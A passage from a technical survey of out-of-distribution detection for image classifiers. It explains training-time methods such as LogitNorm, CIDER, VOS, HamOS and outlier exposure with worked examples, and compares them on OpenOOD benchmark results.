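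At test time the score is the highest softmax probability, computed from the original logits. Zhang and colleagues describe LogitNorm as normalizing the logits at test time too, but the original paper's scoring formula doesn't include that step. Normalizing would discard the length of the logit vector, which helps distinguish ID images from outliers. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the average length was 12.80 for ID images and 10.91 for photographs of house numbers. After LogitNorm training, it was 1.48 and 0.49. With ten classes, vectors of length 12.80 and 10.91 can both give a top probability above 99.9%, so the softmax scores may hardly differ. A vector of length 1.48 can give at most about 35%, and one of length 0.49 about 16%.

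The loss is the same at every vector length, so it doesn't guarantee that OOD vectors will be shorter than ID ones. This gap is an observed regularity, much like the one behind the energy score. Small logits alone are not enough for good detection. When Wei and colleagues added a length penalty to ordinary cross-entropy, the lengths fell to 1.90 and 1.74, too close to separate ID from OOD inputs. Average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 57.6%, whereas LogitNorm lowered it to 15.7%.

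One drawback is that the classifier's probabilities no longer match its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 67 percentage points. The classifier was right about 95% of the time, so a gap that large means it was underconfident. Dividing all logits by a single constant, fitted on held-out images, reduced the gap to 0.4 points.

LogitNorm also changes which post-hoc score works best. After ordinary training, the energy score had a lower FPR95 than softmax (26.8% against 49.5%). After LogitNorm, the energy score's FPR95 was 19.1%, which was worse than softmax's. One likely reason is that when all the logits are close to zero, their exponentials are all close to one, so the energy score mostly reflects the average logit instead of the largest. Wei and colleagues had already rescaled the logits inside the energy score to counter this.

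Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, found that after LogitNorm, the features of CIFAR-10 training images varied mainly along a few directions and hardly at all along many others. That leaves less information for detectors that use the features, and LogitNorm did badly in combination with ReAct. Ding and colleagues blame the division by the length of the logit vector. This length is nearly proportional to the length of the feature vector, so LogitNorm in effect divides by the features' distance from the origin, and they argue that this draws the features toward the origin. The measurements are more convincing than the argument, since the loss does not favor short vectors over long ones.

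Their revision, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the average distance to the *decision boundaries* instead. The boundary between two classes consists of the feature vectors that give both classes the same logit. If *m* is the predicted class and *w*ᵢ is the weight vector of class *i* in the last layer, the distance to the boundary with class *i* is

*d*ᵢ = (*z*ₘ − *z*ᵢ) / ‖*w*ₘ − *w*ᵢ‖

Suppose the dog's weight vector is 1 away from the cat's and 2 away from the horse's. If the logits are 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for horse, the distances to the decision boundaries are (4 − 2)/1 = 2 for dog versus cat and (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 for dog versus horse, which average 1.75. The loss then uses the logits divided by 1.75, or about (1.14, 2.29, 0.57).

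ELogitNorm has no temperature τ to tune and doesn't need one, because the last layer's weights can serve the same purpose. Enlarging them increases the logits but leaves the distances unchanged, and training adjusts them automatically. Lengthening the features has no benefit because, apart from the effect of the biases, it increases the logits and the distances by the same factor.

In tests by Ding and colleagues, the retrained models' features kept more of their variation, and the models worked well with softmax and also with *k*-NN, ReAct and SCALE. Detection improved mostly for far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, near-OOD detection with the softmax score was slightly worse than after ordinary training.

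### Arranging the classes on a sphere

*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces CIDER, which also removes length from the loss but controls how the classes are arranged as well. A small extra network, the *projection head*, compresses the features to a vector of 128 numbers. Dividing this vector by its length gives a vector *u* on a sphere of radius one, where only direction matters.

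Each class *k* has a center, called its *prototype* μₖ, which also lies on the sphere. Recomputing every prototype from the whole training set would be slow, so CIDER keeps a running average. Each new dog image moves the dog prototype slightly toward that image's vector, and CIDER then rescales the prototype to length one.

The first part of the loss, *compactness*, pulls each image toward its own prototype:

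*L*(compact) = −log [exp(*u*·μₜ / τ) / (exp(*u*·μ₁ / τ) + … + exp(*u*·μₖ / τ))]

The product *u*·μₖ is the cosine of the angle between the image and the prototype, so this is cross-entropy with cosines in place of logits. It can be low even if two prototypes are fairly close, provided that the images stay closer to their own. The second part, *dispersion*, therefore pushes the prototypes apart. For each class *i* it takes

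log [average over the other classes *j* of exp(μᵢ·μⱼ / τ)]

and averages the result over all classes. Ming and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which makes the exponential very sensitive to the angle. For prototypes 60° apart it is about 148, for 90° it is 1, and for 120° it is 0.007. The total loss is the dispersion plus twice the compactness.

Ming and colleagues spread out the classes because they expect OOD inputs to fall between them. Their example is a fox, which resembles both a cat and a dog. A fox midway between the two prototypes is only 30° from each if they are 60° apart, but 60° from each if they are 120° apart, which makes it easier for a distance-based detector to spot. They use *k*-NN distance as the score. CIDER trains no final classification layer, so the builder has to fit one to the finished features before the model can assign labels.

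Dispersion seems to help up to a point. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured the angles that several training methods produced. An older loss, which pulls each class together without explicitly spreading the classes apart, left the classes 54° apart on average and OOD images 21° from the ID data. With CIDER the figures were 96° and 59°. Ten directions can be at most about 96.4° apart on average, so CIDER was almost at the limit. Li and Zhang's own method left the classes only 86° apart but OOD images 79° from the ID data, so something other than class spacing must matter once the classes are well spread.

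The compactness loss can also make detection worse, because it encourages the network to ignore details that differ between dogs, and the same details might distinguish a dog from a wolf. In Ming and colleagues' tests with a CIFAR-100 classifier, CIDER had the best average AUROC of the methods they compared, but on photographs of places it scored 73.4%, slightly below the softmax baseline's 74.2%.

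### Making outliers in feature space

CIDER leaves gaps between the classes but gives the network no examples of what might fall there. Realistic images of unknown objects are difficult to generate, so Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis), generate artificial *feature vectors* instead, which have far fewer dimensions than images. They developed the method mainly for object detection, where a driving system might confidently label a moose as one of its known classes, but it also works for classifying whole images.

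During training, VOS keeps a queue of recent feature vectors for each class. It uses these to estimate the mean of each class and a shared covariance matrix, the same statistics that a Mahalanobis detector uses. It then samples vectors from each class's normal distribution and keeps those whose probability density is below a small value ε. These vectors serve as outliers and go straight into the last layer, which computes logits for them as if they had come from an image.

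The network then learns to tell the two kinds of vector apart. With *S* as the energy score and *g* as a small learned function, VOS computes the probability that an input is ID as

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*(*S*)))

and adds a second term to the classification loss:

*L*(uncertainty) = −(average of log *p* over ID inputs) − (average of log(1 − *p*) over outliers)

This is binary cross-entropy, which pushes *p* toward one for ID inputs and toward zero for outliers. A constant β scales the term. At test time, *p* is the score. Sampling and training alternate because the features change as the weights are updated, so outliers sampled earlier no longer match them.

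VOS samples its outliers from the normal distribution meant to describe the ID features. This is a weakness because, in many dimensions, even the rarest samples from a normal distribution are not much farther from the mean than ordinary ones. With 512 features, the size used in ResNet-18, a typical sample lies about 22.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 samples would lie at about 25, about 12% farther. If the normal distribution fits well, VOS in effect trains the network to reject unusual ID inputs. With a poor fit, the samples may land almost anywhere, including among real ID features.

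Li and Zhang plotted the samples for a CIFAR-10 model, and some VOS outliers appeared to lie inside ID clusters. In their tests on CIFAR-10, VOS averaged an FPR95 of 42.4%, about the same as the 41.9% of the energy score without retraining, and both varied widely from run to run. VOS also adds its outliers at the last layer, so they can correct that layer, but the earlier layers get no unfamiliar images to learn from.

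NPOS drops the assumption of normal distributions. It uses nearest-neighbor distances to find training features at the edges of the ID data. According to Li and Zhang, it then adds random noise to these features to make outliers. It also trains the features on a sphere, and the usual score is *k*-NN distance. The outliers follow the actual shape of the data but stay close to their starting points. In Li and Zhang's plots, they bunched together, so the network trained on only a few kinds of outlier.

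Li and Zhang's method, HamOS, lets the samples travel farther. It has an ordinary classification layer and a separate projection head that places images on a sphere, as in CIDER. The outliers are points on this sphere. For a pair of neighboring classes, such as cats and dogs, the sampling works as follows:

1. Start at the midpoint between the centers of the two classes, moved out to the surface of the sphere.
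2. Measure how unfamiliar the point is. This "OOD-ness" is the average of its distances to the *k*-th nearest cat and the *k*-th nearest dog.
3. Give the point a push in a random direction and move it in a series of small steps, letting the slope of the OOD-ness bend its path toward less familiar regions.
4. Decide whether to keep the new position, then repeat from step 2 with a new push and collect the positions along the way.

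The technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, borrows its equations from the physics of a moving body. The point has a potential energy of −log(OOD-ness), so unfamiliar regions are like valleys, and a kinetic energy that depends on its speed. The program adds the two to get *H*, and accepts a move with probability exp(*H*(before) − *H*(after)), or always if *H* has fallen. Exact motion without friction would keep *H* constant. The small steps come close to that, so the program can accept nearly every move, even a long one. Samples made by adding a little noise each time would resemble one another much more.

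The OOD-ness considers only two classes, so a point far from the cats and dogs can still land among the horses. HamOS therefore estimates the density of every ID class at the new position and rejects the point if the highest density exceeds the density at the starting midpoint by more than a set margin.

The training loss is the sum of three terms: ordinary cross-entropy for the classification layer, CIDER's loss for the sphere, and a term for the outliers. The outlier term is meant to give each outlier a low probability for every class. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the closest the network can come is to make them equal. Anyone implementing the method should check the sign of this term, because the paper's formula, as printed, is highest when the probabilities are equal, so minimizing it would push each outlier toward a single class.

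Li and Zhang fine-tune a trained classifier with HamOS for 20 epochs and then use *k*-NN distance on the sphere as the score. The model keeps its classification layer, so softmax and other logit-based scores remain available. Several variants of the sampler all did better than a simple random walk. However, the method has many settings to choose, including *k*, the step size, the number of steps and rounds, the margin and the weight of the outlier term.

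VOS, NPOS and HamOS can only produce outliers that the network's features can represent. They help with a fox whose features fall between the cat and dog clusters. If the network maps a wolf to the middle of the dog cluster, a good artificial outlier would have to lie there too, but HamOS is designed to reject such points because the network could not separate them from real dogs.

### Changing what the network has to learn

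To move the wolf, the network needs features that ordinary classification does not require. One way to get them is to add a *self-supervised* task, whose correct answers come from the images themselves instead of human labels. Rotation prediction (RotPred) rotates each training image by a random multiple of 90° and trains a second output layer to predict the angle. The total loss is the cross-entropy for the class plus a weighted cross-entropy for the angle.

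A network can often classify a horse from its color and coat. To detect whether the horse is upside down, it also has to represent where the legs and head are. These extra features may help separate a horse from a donkey. The task is also useful at test time, because the detector can rotate a new input by a known angle. A network trained to predict the rotation of only cats, dogs and horses should make more mistakes on a teapot. Zhang and colleagues describe the score as a combination of both output layers.

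The method depends on images having a right way up. Satellite photographs and microscope slides usually don't, so the network couldn't reliably predict the rotation of even familiar inputs. Near-OOD inputs, on the other hand, can be too easy to orient. A wolf has its legs and head in the same places as a dog, so the network can probably predict its rotation, and the rotation part of the score will be high. Zhang and colleagues found RotPred very effective on CIFAR-10 but saw no clear advantage on larger datasets.

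Data augmentation changes the training images but keeps the task the same. AugMix blends each image with distorted copies of itself, in proportions that keep the result looking natural, and leaves the label unchanged. It was designed to help classifiers handle covariate shift, but it counts as a training-time method here because the weights it produces also affect detection.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps by making the network rely less on *spurious features*, patterns that correlate with a class in the training data but don't define it. If a classifier identifies dogs partly by a fine texture, an unfamiliar object with the same texture can produce a large logit for dog. Distorting the texture while keeping the label makes texture a less reliable clue, so the network has to use the animal's shape instead.

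Their own results only partly fit this explanation. StyleAugment should be especially helpful if it is right, because it repaints training images in different artistic styles to make the network rely on shape more than texture. But on a 200-class version of ImageNet, it lowered near-OOD AUROC with the softmax score from 83.3% to 81.0%. It also lowered accuracy. Of the six augmentation methods in that test, the two that improved accuracy most, RegMixup and AugMix, also improved near-OOD detection, and the three that reduced accuracy also reduced detection. Augmentation may therefore help mainly by producing a better classifier.

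The effect of augmentation also depends on the post-hoc score. RegMixup, which adds blends of different training images, had the highest near-OOD AUROC of the six with softmax but the lowest with ASH, where it fell three percentage points below ordinary training. A builder who changes the augmentation should therefore reconsider which post-hoc score to use. Augmentation can also remove information that matters. If color distinguishes a known species from an unknown one, training the network to ignore changes in color will make the unknown species harder to detect.

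### Altering only the backward pass

Xu and colleagues proposed ISH (intermediate tensor shaping) along with SCALE. Training a network involves a *forward pass*, which computes the logits and the loss, and a *backward pass*, which computes how to adjust each weight. ISH modifies the adjustment to the last layer's weights in the backward pass and leaves the images, the forward pass and the loss unchanged.

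Normally, that adjustment is the product of the features *a* and the error in each logit. For an image that the classifier calls a dog with a probability of 84%, the error for a true dog is 16 percentage points, so the dog's weight vector moves toward *a* by an amount proportional to 0.16. ISH replaces *a* with exp(*r*) · *a*, where *r* is the ratio that SCALE uses. With η as the learning rate, the update becomes

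*W* → *W* − η · (sum over images of error × exp(*r*) · *a*)

In the earlier SCALE example, exp(*r*) was about 12.2 for spread-out activations and 3.5 for concentrated ones. A training image with spread-out activations would therefore have three and a half times as much influence on the last layer as one with concentrated activations, given the same error and features of similar size. Xu and colleagues interpret a high *r* as a sign that an image is typical of the training distribution. They expect the network to respond more strongly to familiar inputs if the most typical images dominate the final stage of training.

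Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 in this way for ten epochs and then used SCALE with the energy score. The architecture stays the same, so other post-hoc scores would also work. The reweighting probably accounts for only part of the improvement, since ten more epochs of ordinary training gave about half of the gain in near-OOD AUROC. They also reduced the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, and found that this helped. Also, *r* is never below one, so every factor is at least *e*, or about 2.7. ISH therefore raises the last layer's learning rate for all images, as well as giving some images more weight than others.

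Like SCALE, ISH also depends on *r* being a good measure of how typical an image is, which is doubtful for networks whose features can be negative. Even where *r* works as intended, ISH gives the least weight to unusual ID images such as the blurry dog. FPR95 depends heavily on those images, so ISH could improve the average separation and still leave FPR95 high.

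## Retraining with example outliers

Outlier exposure trains a classifier on real examples of unfamiliar inputs alongside its usual training data. If the network places wolves in the middle of the dog cluster, training on photographs of wolves can help it learn features that separate the two. But the builder must collect outliers before deployment, without knowing what inputs the classifier will receive.

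### Outlier exposure step by step

The first step is to choose an outlier set. For CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For larger photographs they used ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, and for text they used sentences from Wikipedia. Researchers have since stopped using 80 Million Tiny Images because it contains offensive and prejudiced material. *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) uses 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset of that collection prepared by Hendrycks and colleagues.

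The builder then removes anything that belongs to the ID classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that also appear in CIFAR, but this alone would leave in other photographs of cats and dogs. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, removed every image whose label matched an ID class. This is safer, but it requires labeled outliers.

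The third step adds a term to the training loss. For an ID image *x* with true class *t* and an outlier *x*′, the loss is

*L* = −log *p*ₜ(*x*) + β · [−(log *p*₁(*x*′) + … + log *p*ₖ(*x*′)) / *k*]

where *k* is the number of classes and β is a weight. The first part is the usual cross-entropy. The second part is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the prediction for the outlier, and it is lowest when every class gets the same probability.

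Suppose the outlier is a teapot, with logits of 2 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for horse. The probabilities are 11.4%, 84.4% and 4.2%. Their negative logarithms are 2.17, 0.17 and 3.17, which average 1.84. If each class had a probability of one third, the average would be 1.10, the minimum for three classes. With β = 0.5, the teapot adds 0.92 to the loss.

The slope of the outlier term with respect to each logit is that class's probability minus one third. This gives −0.22 for cat, 0.51 for dog and −0.29 for horse. Training moves against the slope, so it lowers the dog logit and raises the other two. Subtracting these slopes from the logits would cut the probability of dog from 84% to 72%. In practice, training changes the network's weights, so each step also affects the output for other images. This can make the network less confident about outliers it has never seen, but it can also make it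 less accurate on dogs.

The last step is to set β. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, chosen with validation outliers separate from the test sets. They found that training from scratch with outliers could work better than fine-tuning.

### Adding an "unknown" class

A more obvious idea is to give the classifier a fourth output, "unknown", and label every outlier with it. The detector then flags inputs with a high probability of "unknown". This separates outliers from ambiguous inputs. An animal that could be a cat or a dog can get nearly 50% for each and almost nothing for "unknown", so the detector accepts it. After outlier exposure, a top softmax probability of 50% could mean either an ambiguous animal or an outlier.

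The extra class has practical drawbacks. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compared the two methods on photographs of plant diseases, using a five-class model to which the extra class added a sixth output. The new class disrupted the features the fine-tuned model had learned, so the researchers restarted from a network trained on ImageNet. Outlier exposure could continue from the fine-tuned classifier because it kept the same five outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a reject class. Training on outliers improved it, but it still performed worse than outlier exposure with ordinary classes.

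An "unknown" class also has to cover everything that is not a cat, dog or horse, and those things may have little in common. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, showed that a model can learn a narrower class than this. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class, and tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. It flagged bottles and cans as unknown, which resemble cups, but did not reliably flag hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

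This test shows that a network trained with an unknown class does not necessarily learn a general idea of "none of these". Recognizing cups and skyscrapers as outliers did not require it to learn how a hamster differs from a porcupine. The test used only two kinds of outlier, so it does not show that an unknown class trained on thousands of kinds would fail in the same way.

### Outliers unlike those in training

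In 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that outlier exposure carries over to new kinds of outlier. On several OOD test sets that shared no images with the outlier set, average AUROC with the softmax score rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. A classifier of house numbers, whose average AUROC was already 98%, got better at flagging emojis after exposure to ordinary photographs.

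Variety among the outliers mattered more than their number. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, its AUPR was 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and further classes added little. Cutting 80 Million Tiny Images to 50,000 pictures hardly reduced detection performance. However, a CIFAR-100 classifier barely improved at detection when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

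A test set can share no images with the outlier set and still contain very similar ones. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) concluded that this similarity largely explains the strong results of outlier exposure on small benchmarks. For each OOD test image, they measured the average distance from its features to those of its nearest neighbors in the outlier set. AUROC after outlier exposure fell as this distance grew. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the nearest neighbors of OOD test images tended to come from the outlier set rather than from CIFAR-10. This pattern was much less consistent with ImageNet.

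The benefit was also less consistent at that scale. Wang, Vaze and Han trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet and on a set of bird species, then tested them on classes left out of training. They used two outlier sets: Places, a collection of scenes, and YFCC15M, a large general collection of photographs. With the largest logit as the score, AUROC was as follows:

| Outliers used in training | ImageNet, easier new classes | ImageNet, harder new classes | Birds, easier new species | Birds, harder new species |
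|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 75.1% | 88.3% | 79.3% |
| Places | 82.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 73.8% |
| YFCC15M | 79.4% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 70.3% |

Training with Places as the outlier set helped slightly on ImageNet, but both outlier sets made the detector considerably worse at spotting new bird species. Photographs of streets and kitchens contain little information about how one species differs from another.

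Distance correlates with AUROC but may not explain the differences in it, because outlier sets also differ in other ways. Overlap doesn't invalidate the original results either, since a varied outlier set helps partly by containing examples close to most inputs. But a builder can expect similar gains only if the outliers in deployment are about as close to the outlier set as the benchmark's were. In tests by Wang, Fang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average FPR95 of 4.7% on five OOD sets after outlier exposure, but 29.4% on CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like those in CIFAR-10. Very distant outliers can also be a problem. Li and colleagues found that exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to natural images improved detection on most sets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits.

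### A bound based on distance

Wang, Fang and colleagues derived a bound that relates a detector's performance on real outliers to their distance from the training outliers. They measure this distance with the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that the examples in one distribution must be moved to turn it into the other. If two training outliers have values of 1 and 2 on some feature, and two real outliers have values of 4 and 5, the distance is 3.

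The *risk* is the average loss on ID inputs plus β times the average outlier loss. Under certain assumptions, and with high probability, the trained network satisfies

risk with real outliers ≤ lowest possible risk with training outliers + β · *c* · *W* + sampling error

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance between the training outliers and the real ones, and the constant *c* limits how quickly the outlier loss can change as the input changes. The sampling error shrinks as the builder collects more ID images and outliers, but the middle term does not. For example, collecting a million more pictures of kitchens would not reduce the middle term when the real outliers are birds.

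Their method, DAL (distributional-augmented OOD learning), tries to reduce the middle term. Instead of training on the outliers as they are, it trains on the worst distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of them. The bound then becomes

risk with real outliers ≤ lowest possible worst-case risk within ρ + β · *c* · max(*W* − ρ, 0) + sampling error

With *W* = 3, raising ρ from 0 to 3 removes the middle term. But it makes the first term larger, because the network has to do well on a wider range of outliers, some of which may look like ID inputs. The best value of ρ is between 0 and 3, but the theorem does not specify it.

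Searching over whole distributions is impractical, so DAL shifts each outlier's feature vector in ten small steps, moving it in the direction that most increases the outlier loss, with a penalty for moving far. It adjusts the penalty to keep the average shift near ρ, then trains the network on the shifted features together with ordinary ID images. In the paper's tests on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 43.1% with plain outlier exposure to 29.7% with DAL. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, FPR95 fell from 29.4% to 25.5%.

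These results support the method more than the theorem does. A builder cannot calculate the bound without knowing the distance to the real outliers, and *c* may be very large for a deep network. The risk is also an average loss, not the share of outliers that the detector misses. Because this is an upper bound, a large distance weakens the guarantee but does not show that detection will be poor.

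### Lower accuracy on familiar classes

Outlier exposure can also make the classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers, using a β of 0.5. They tested the networks on images of the same classes from other collections, and on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, snow and other distortions. Outlier exposure cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points under these covariate shifts, and it also reduced accuracy on ordinary test images.

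Li and colleagues attribute this to training the network to give all classes similar probabilities on a large and varied set of inputs. A dog in heavy snow may resemble some of the outliers more than it resembles the dogs in the training set. If so, the network gives all classes similar probabilities for that image too, and small differences between them decide the label.

Hendrycks and colleagues reported a negligible effect on accuracy, but they measured it on ordinary ID images and mostly after brief fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, but with only one architecture and one outlier set, so the loss in accuracy may be smaller elsewhere. AUROC on new classes would not show this loss, so a builder who expects different cameras or weather should measure accuracy under those conditions before and after retraining.

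### Choosing the outliers

Artificial images have generally worked less well than real ones as training outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues used distorted ID images, the network memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. Images from a generator network raised CIFAR-10 AUROC only from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

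Real outliers can give the network a shortcut. If all the ID photographs come from one camera and all the outliers from the web, the network can separate them by sharpness or compression without learning anything about their content. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors tend to overfit such differences between datasets, and may then fail on new classes photographed under familiar conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly found that detection on text improved significantly when they processed the outlier sentences to look more like the ID text.

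Outliers close to the ID data are useful, but they are not enough on their own. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest outliers more weight, the detector got better at flagging difficult cases but slightly worse at flagging plain noise.

One way to get closer outliers is to blend ID images with the outliers already available. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes MixOE, which blends the images pixel by pixel and mixes their target probabilities in the same proportions. Suppose the ID classes are dog, cat and horse, and a teapot is an outlier whose target is split evenly among them. An even blend of a dog and the teapot then has a target of 67% for dog and 17% each for cat and horse. The network learns to lose confidence gradually as an image becomes less like a dog.

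A uniform target may be wrong for close outliers. A wolf is more like a dog than like a horse, and a network trained to give every class the same probability for a wolf may lose features it needs for dogs. *AOE* (2026) argues that uniform targets shrink the margins between classes too much. Its method sets the target from the network's own logits for the outlier, divided by a learned temperature. If a wolf gives logits of 2, 4 and 1 and the temperature is 4, the target is 29% cat, 48% dog and 23% horse. For outliers that resemble no class, the targets approach uniform, so the method offers little advantage.

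Other recent work changes how the detector uses the outliers. Tamang and colleagues add a penalty unless the ID images in each batch outscore the outliers by a set margin. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) learns one set of feature directions that captures most of the variation in ID inputs and another that does the same for outliers. The detector then scores a new input by comparing how well each set reconstructs its features. This method still relies on the training outliers to represent those the detector will encounter in use.

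Some builders cannot collect a varied outlier set. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines by sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare, and nobody can record every kind in advance. *AP-OOD* argues that a detector should be able to benefit from even a few outliers. *BootOOD* (2025) uses artificial outliers made from ID features instead of real ones, partly because even a carefully chosen outlier set may not match the fine distinctions between ID classes.

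### Outlier sets that contain familiar images

Inputs from the deployed system are an attractive source of outliers because they come from the same cameras and users as the inputs the detector will receive. But they are unlabeled, and most of them are probably ID. Large web collections have the same problem to a lesser degree.

In *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, Fukuda and Aizawa (2024) deliberately mixed CIFAR images into an outlier set to measure how much this harms detection. Without any outlier training, the energy score reached an AUROC of 79.5% for CIFAR-100, averaged over six OOD sets.

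| Share of ID images in the outlier set | Outlier exposure | TaylorOE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 91.6% |
| 10% | 89.4% | 91.6% |
| 50% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| 90% | 74.6% | 88.0% |
| 95% | 71.9% | 84.6% |

A few in-distribution (ID) images in the outlier set hardly affect outlier exposure, but when they make up 90% of the set, it can be worse than no retraining. CIFAR-10 was less sensitive to this contamination, with an AUROC of 92.2% even when 95% of the outlier set was ID images, slightly above the 91.8% without outliers.

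ID images mislabeled as outliers do so much harm because the outlier loss is largest when the network is most confident. A dog image with logits of 0 for cat, 8 for dog and −1 for horse has an outlier loss of 5.67, compared with 1.84 for the teapot. The slope of the loss with respect to the dog logit is 0.67, so training on the mislabeled dog reduces the network's confidence in dogs more strongly than training on the teapot does.

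TaylorOE, Fukuda and Aizawa's repair, replaces −log *p* in the outlier term with the first *m* terms of its Taylor series:

(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²/2 + … + (1 − *p*)ᵐ/*m*

(The paper prints factorials in the denominators, but the series for the logarithm has plain integers.) The sum is close to −log *p* when *p* is not too small, but it levels off as *p* approaches zero, while −log *p* grows without limit. Replacing −log *p* with a 30-term sum reduces the slope for the teapot's dog logit only from 0.51 to 0.43, but reduces the slope for the real dog from 0.67 to about 0.004. The real dog therefore has little effect on training, while the teapot still has a large one.

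TaylorOE relies on the network's confidence to tell ID images from outliers, but outlier exposure is meant to correct that confidence. If the network classifies a wolf as a dog with equal confidence, TaylorOE ignores the wolf as well. Fukuda and Aizawa acknowledge that the method reduces the influence of hard examples, and they suggest this is why it combined less well with a technique that generates difficult outliers. The number of terms also needs tuning, because the best value depends on the contamination level and the number of classes.

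Another option is to sort the unlabeled data first. UDG and ETOOD, both described in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, cluster the inputs and use the clusters to pick out inputs that are probably ID. WOODS, an earlier method for learning from unlabeled deployment data, reached an AUROC of 83.5% in Fukuda and Aizawa's test with 95% ID images, close to TaylorOE's 84.6%. Deployment data may be harder still. If only one input in a thousand is OOD, the outlier set is 99.9% ID, well above the highest level Fukuda and Aizawa tested.

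## Which approach detects more on shared benchmarks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use different OOD test sets. Xu and colleagues tested SCALE, their post-hoc score, on DenseNet-101 classifiers for CIFAR-10. Its AUROC averaged 97.3% over six OOD sets, compared with 92.5% for the highest softmax probability. Regmi later tested both scores on the same architecture with the OpenOOD benchmark's test sets. SCALE's lead shrank from almost five percentage points to about two on far-OOD images (92.2% against 90.3%) and to one on near-OOD images (90.0% against 89.0%).

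The six sets in the first test contained only scenes, textures and house numbers, which look very different from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. One of them, a collection of scenes, also has visible artifacts from resizing, so a detector can do well on it without picking up unfamiliar content. Zhang and colleagues left it out of OpenOOD for this reason.

### The four OpenOOD benchmarks

When Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers, they found no consistent choice of test sets. The first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, offered a common one, but it mostly covered small datasets and reported a single training run per method. Some of its training outliers also belonged to the same classes as its test outliers, so a method such as outlier exposure could learn the test classes directly. Version 1.5 corrects these faults and has four standard benchmarks:

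| Classifier trained on | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Outliers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places | 597 ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places | 597 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes |
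| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | None |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes of a larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO contains 5,879 hand-selected images. Zhang and colleagues provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because they could not easily find images that did not overlap with the test sets.

A further set of outliers serves only to tune a detector's settings. No class appears in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets, but the tuning and test images often come from the same source. Tiny ImageNet supplies both tuning images and a near-OOD test set for the two CIFAR benchmarks, and OpenImage-O supplies both tuning and far-OOD test images for the two ImageNet benchmarks. Detectors with adjustable settings may therefore do somewhat better on these benchmarks than they would on outliers from a new source.

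For the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times with each training method and averaged the results. The runs often agreed closely. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of near-OOD AUROC was 0.08 points for LogitNorm, but 3.1 points for MOS, which trains the classifier on a two-level hierarchy of classes. On ImageNet-1K, they used only one ResNet-50 per training method, so a difference of half a point could be due to chance.

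### Small datasets and large ones

The table shows AUROC on the benchmarks with the fewest and the most classes. ViM is a post-hoc score that combines the logits with a measure of how far an input's features depart from the main directions of the training features.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc* | | | | |
| Softmax | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
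| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| *k*-NN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| *Training-time* | | | | |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 74.6% | 91.5% |
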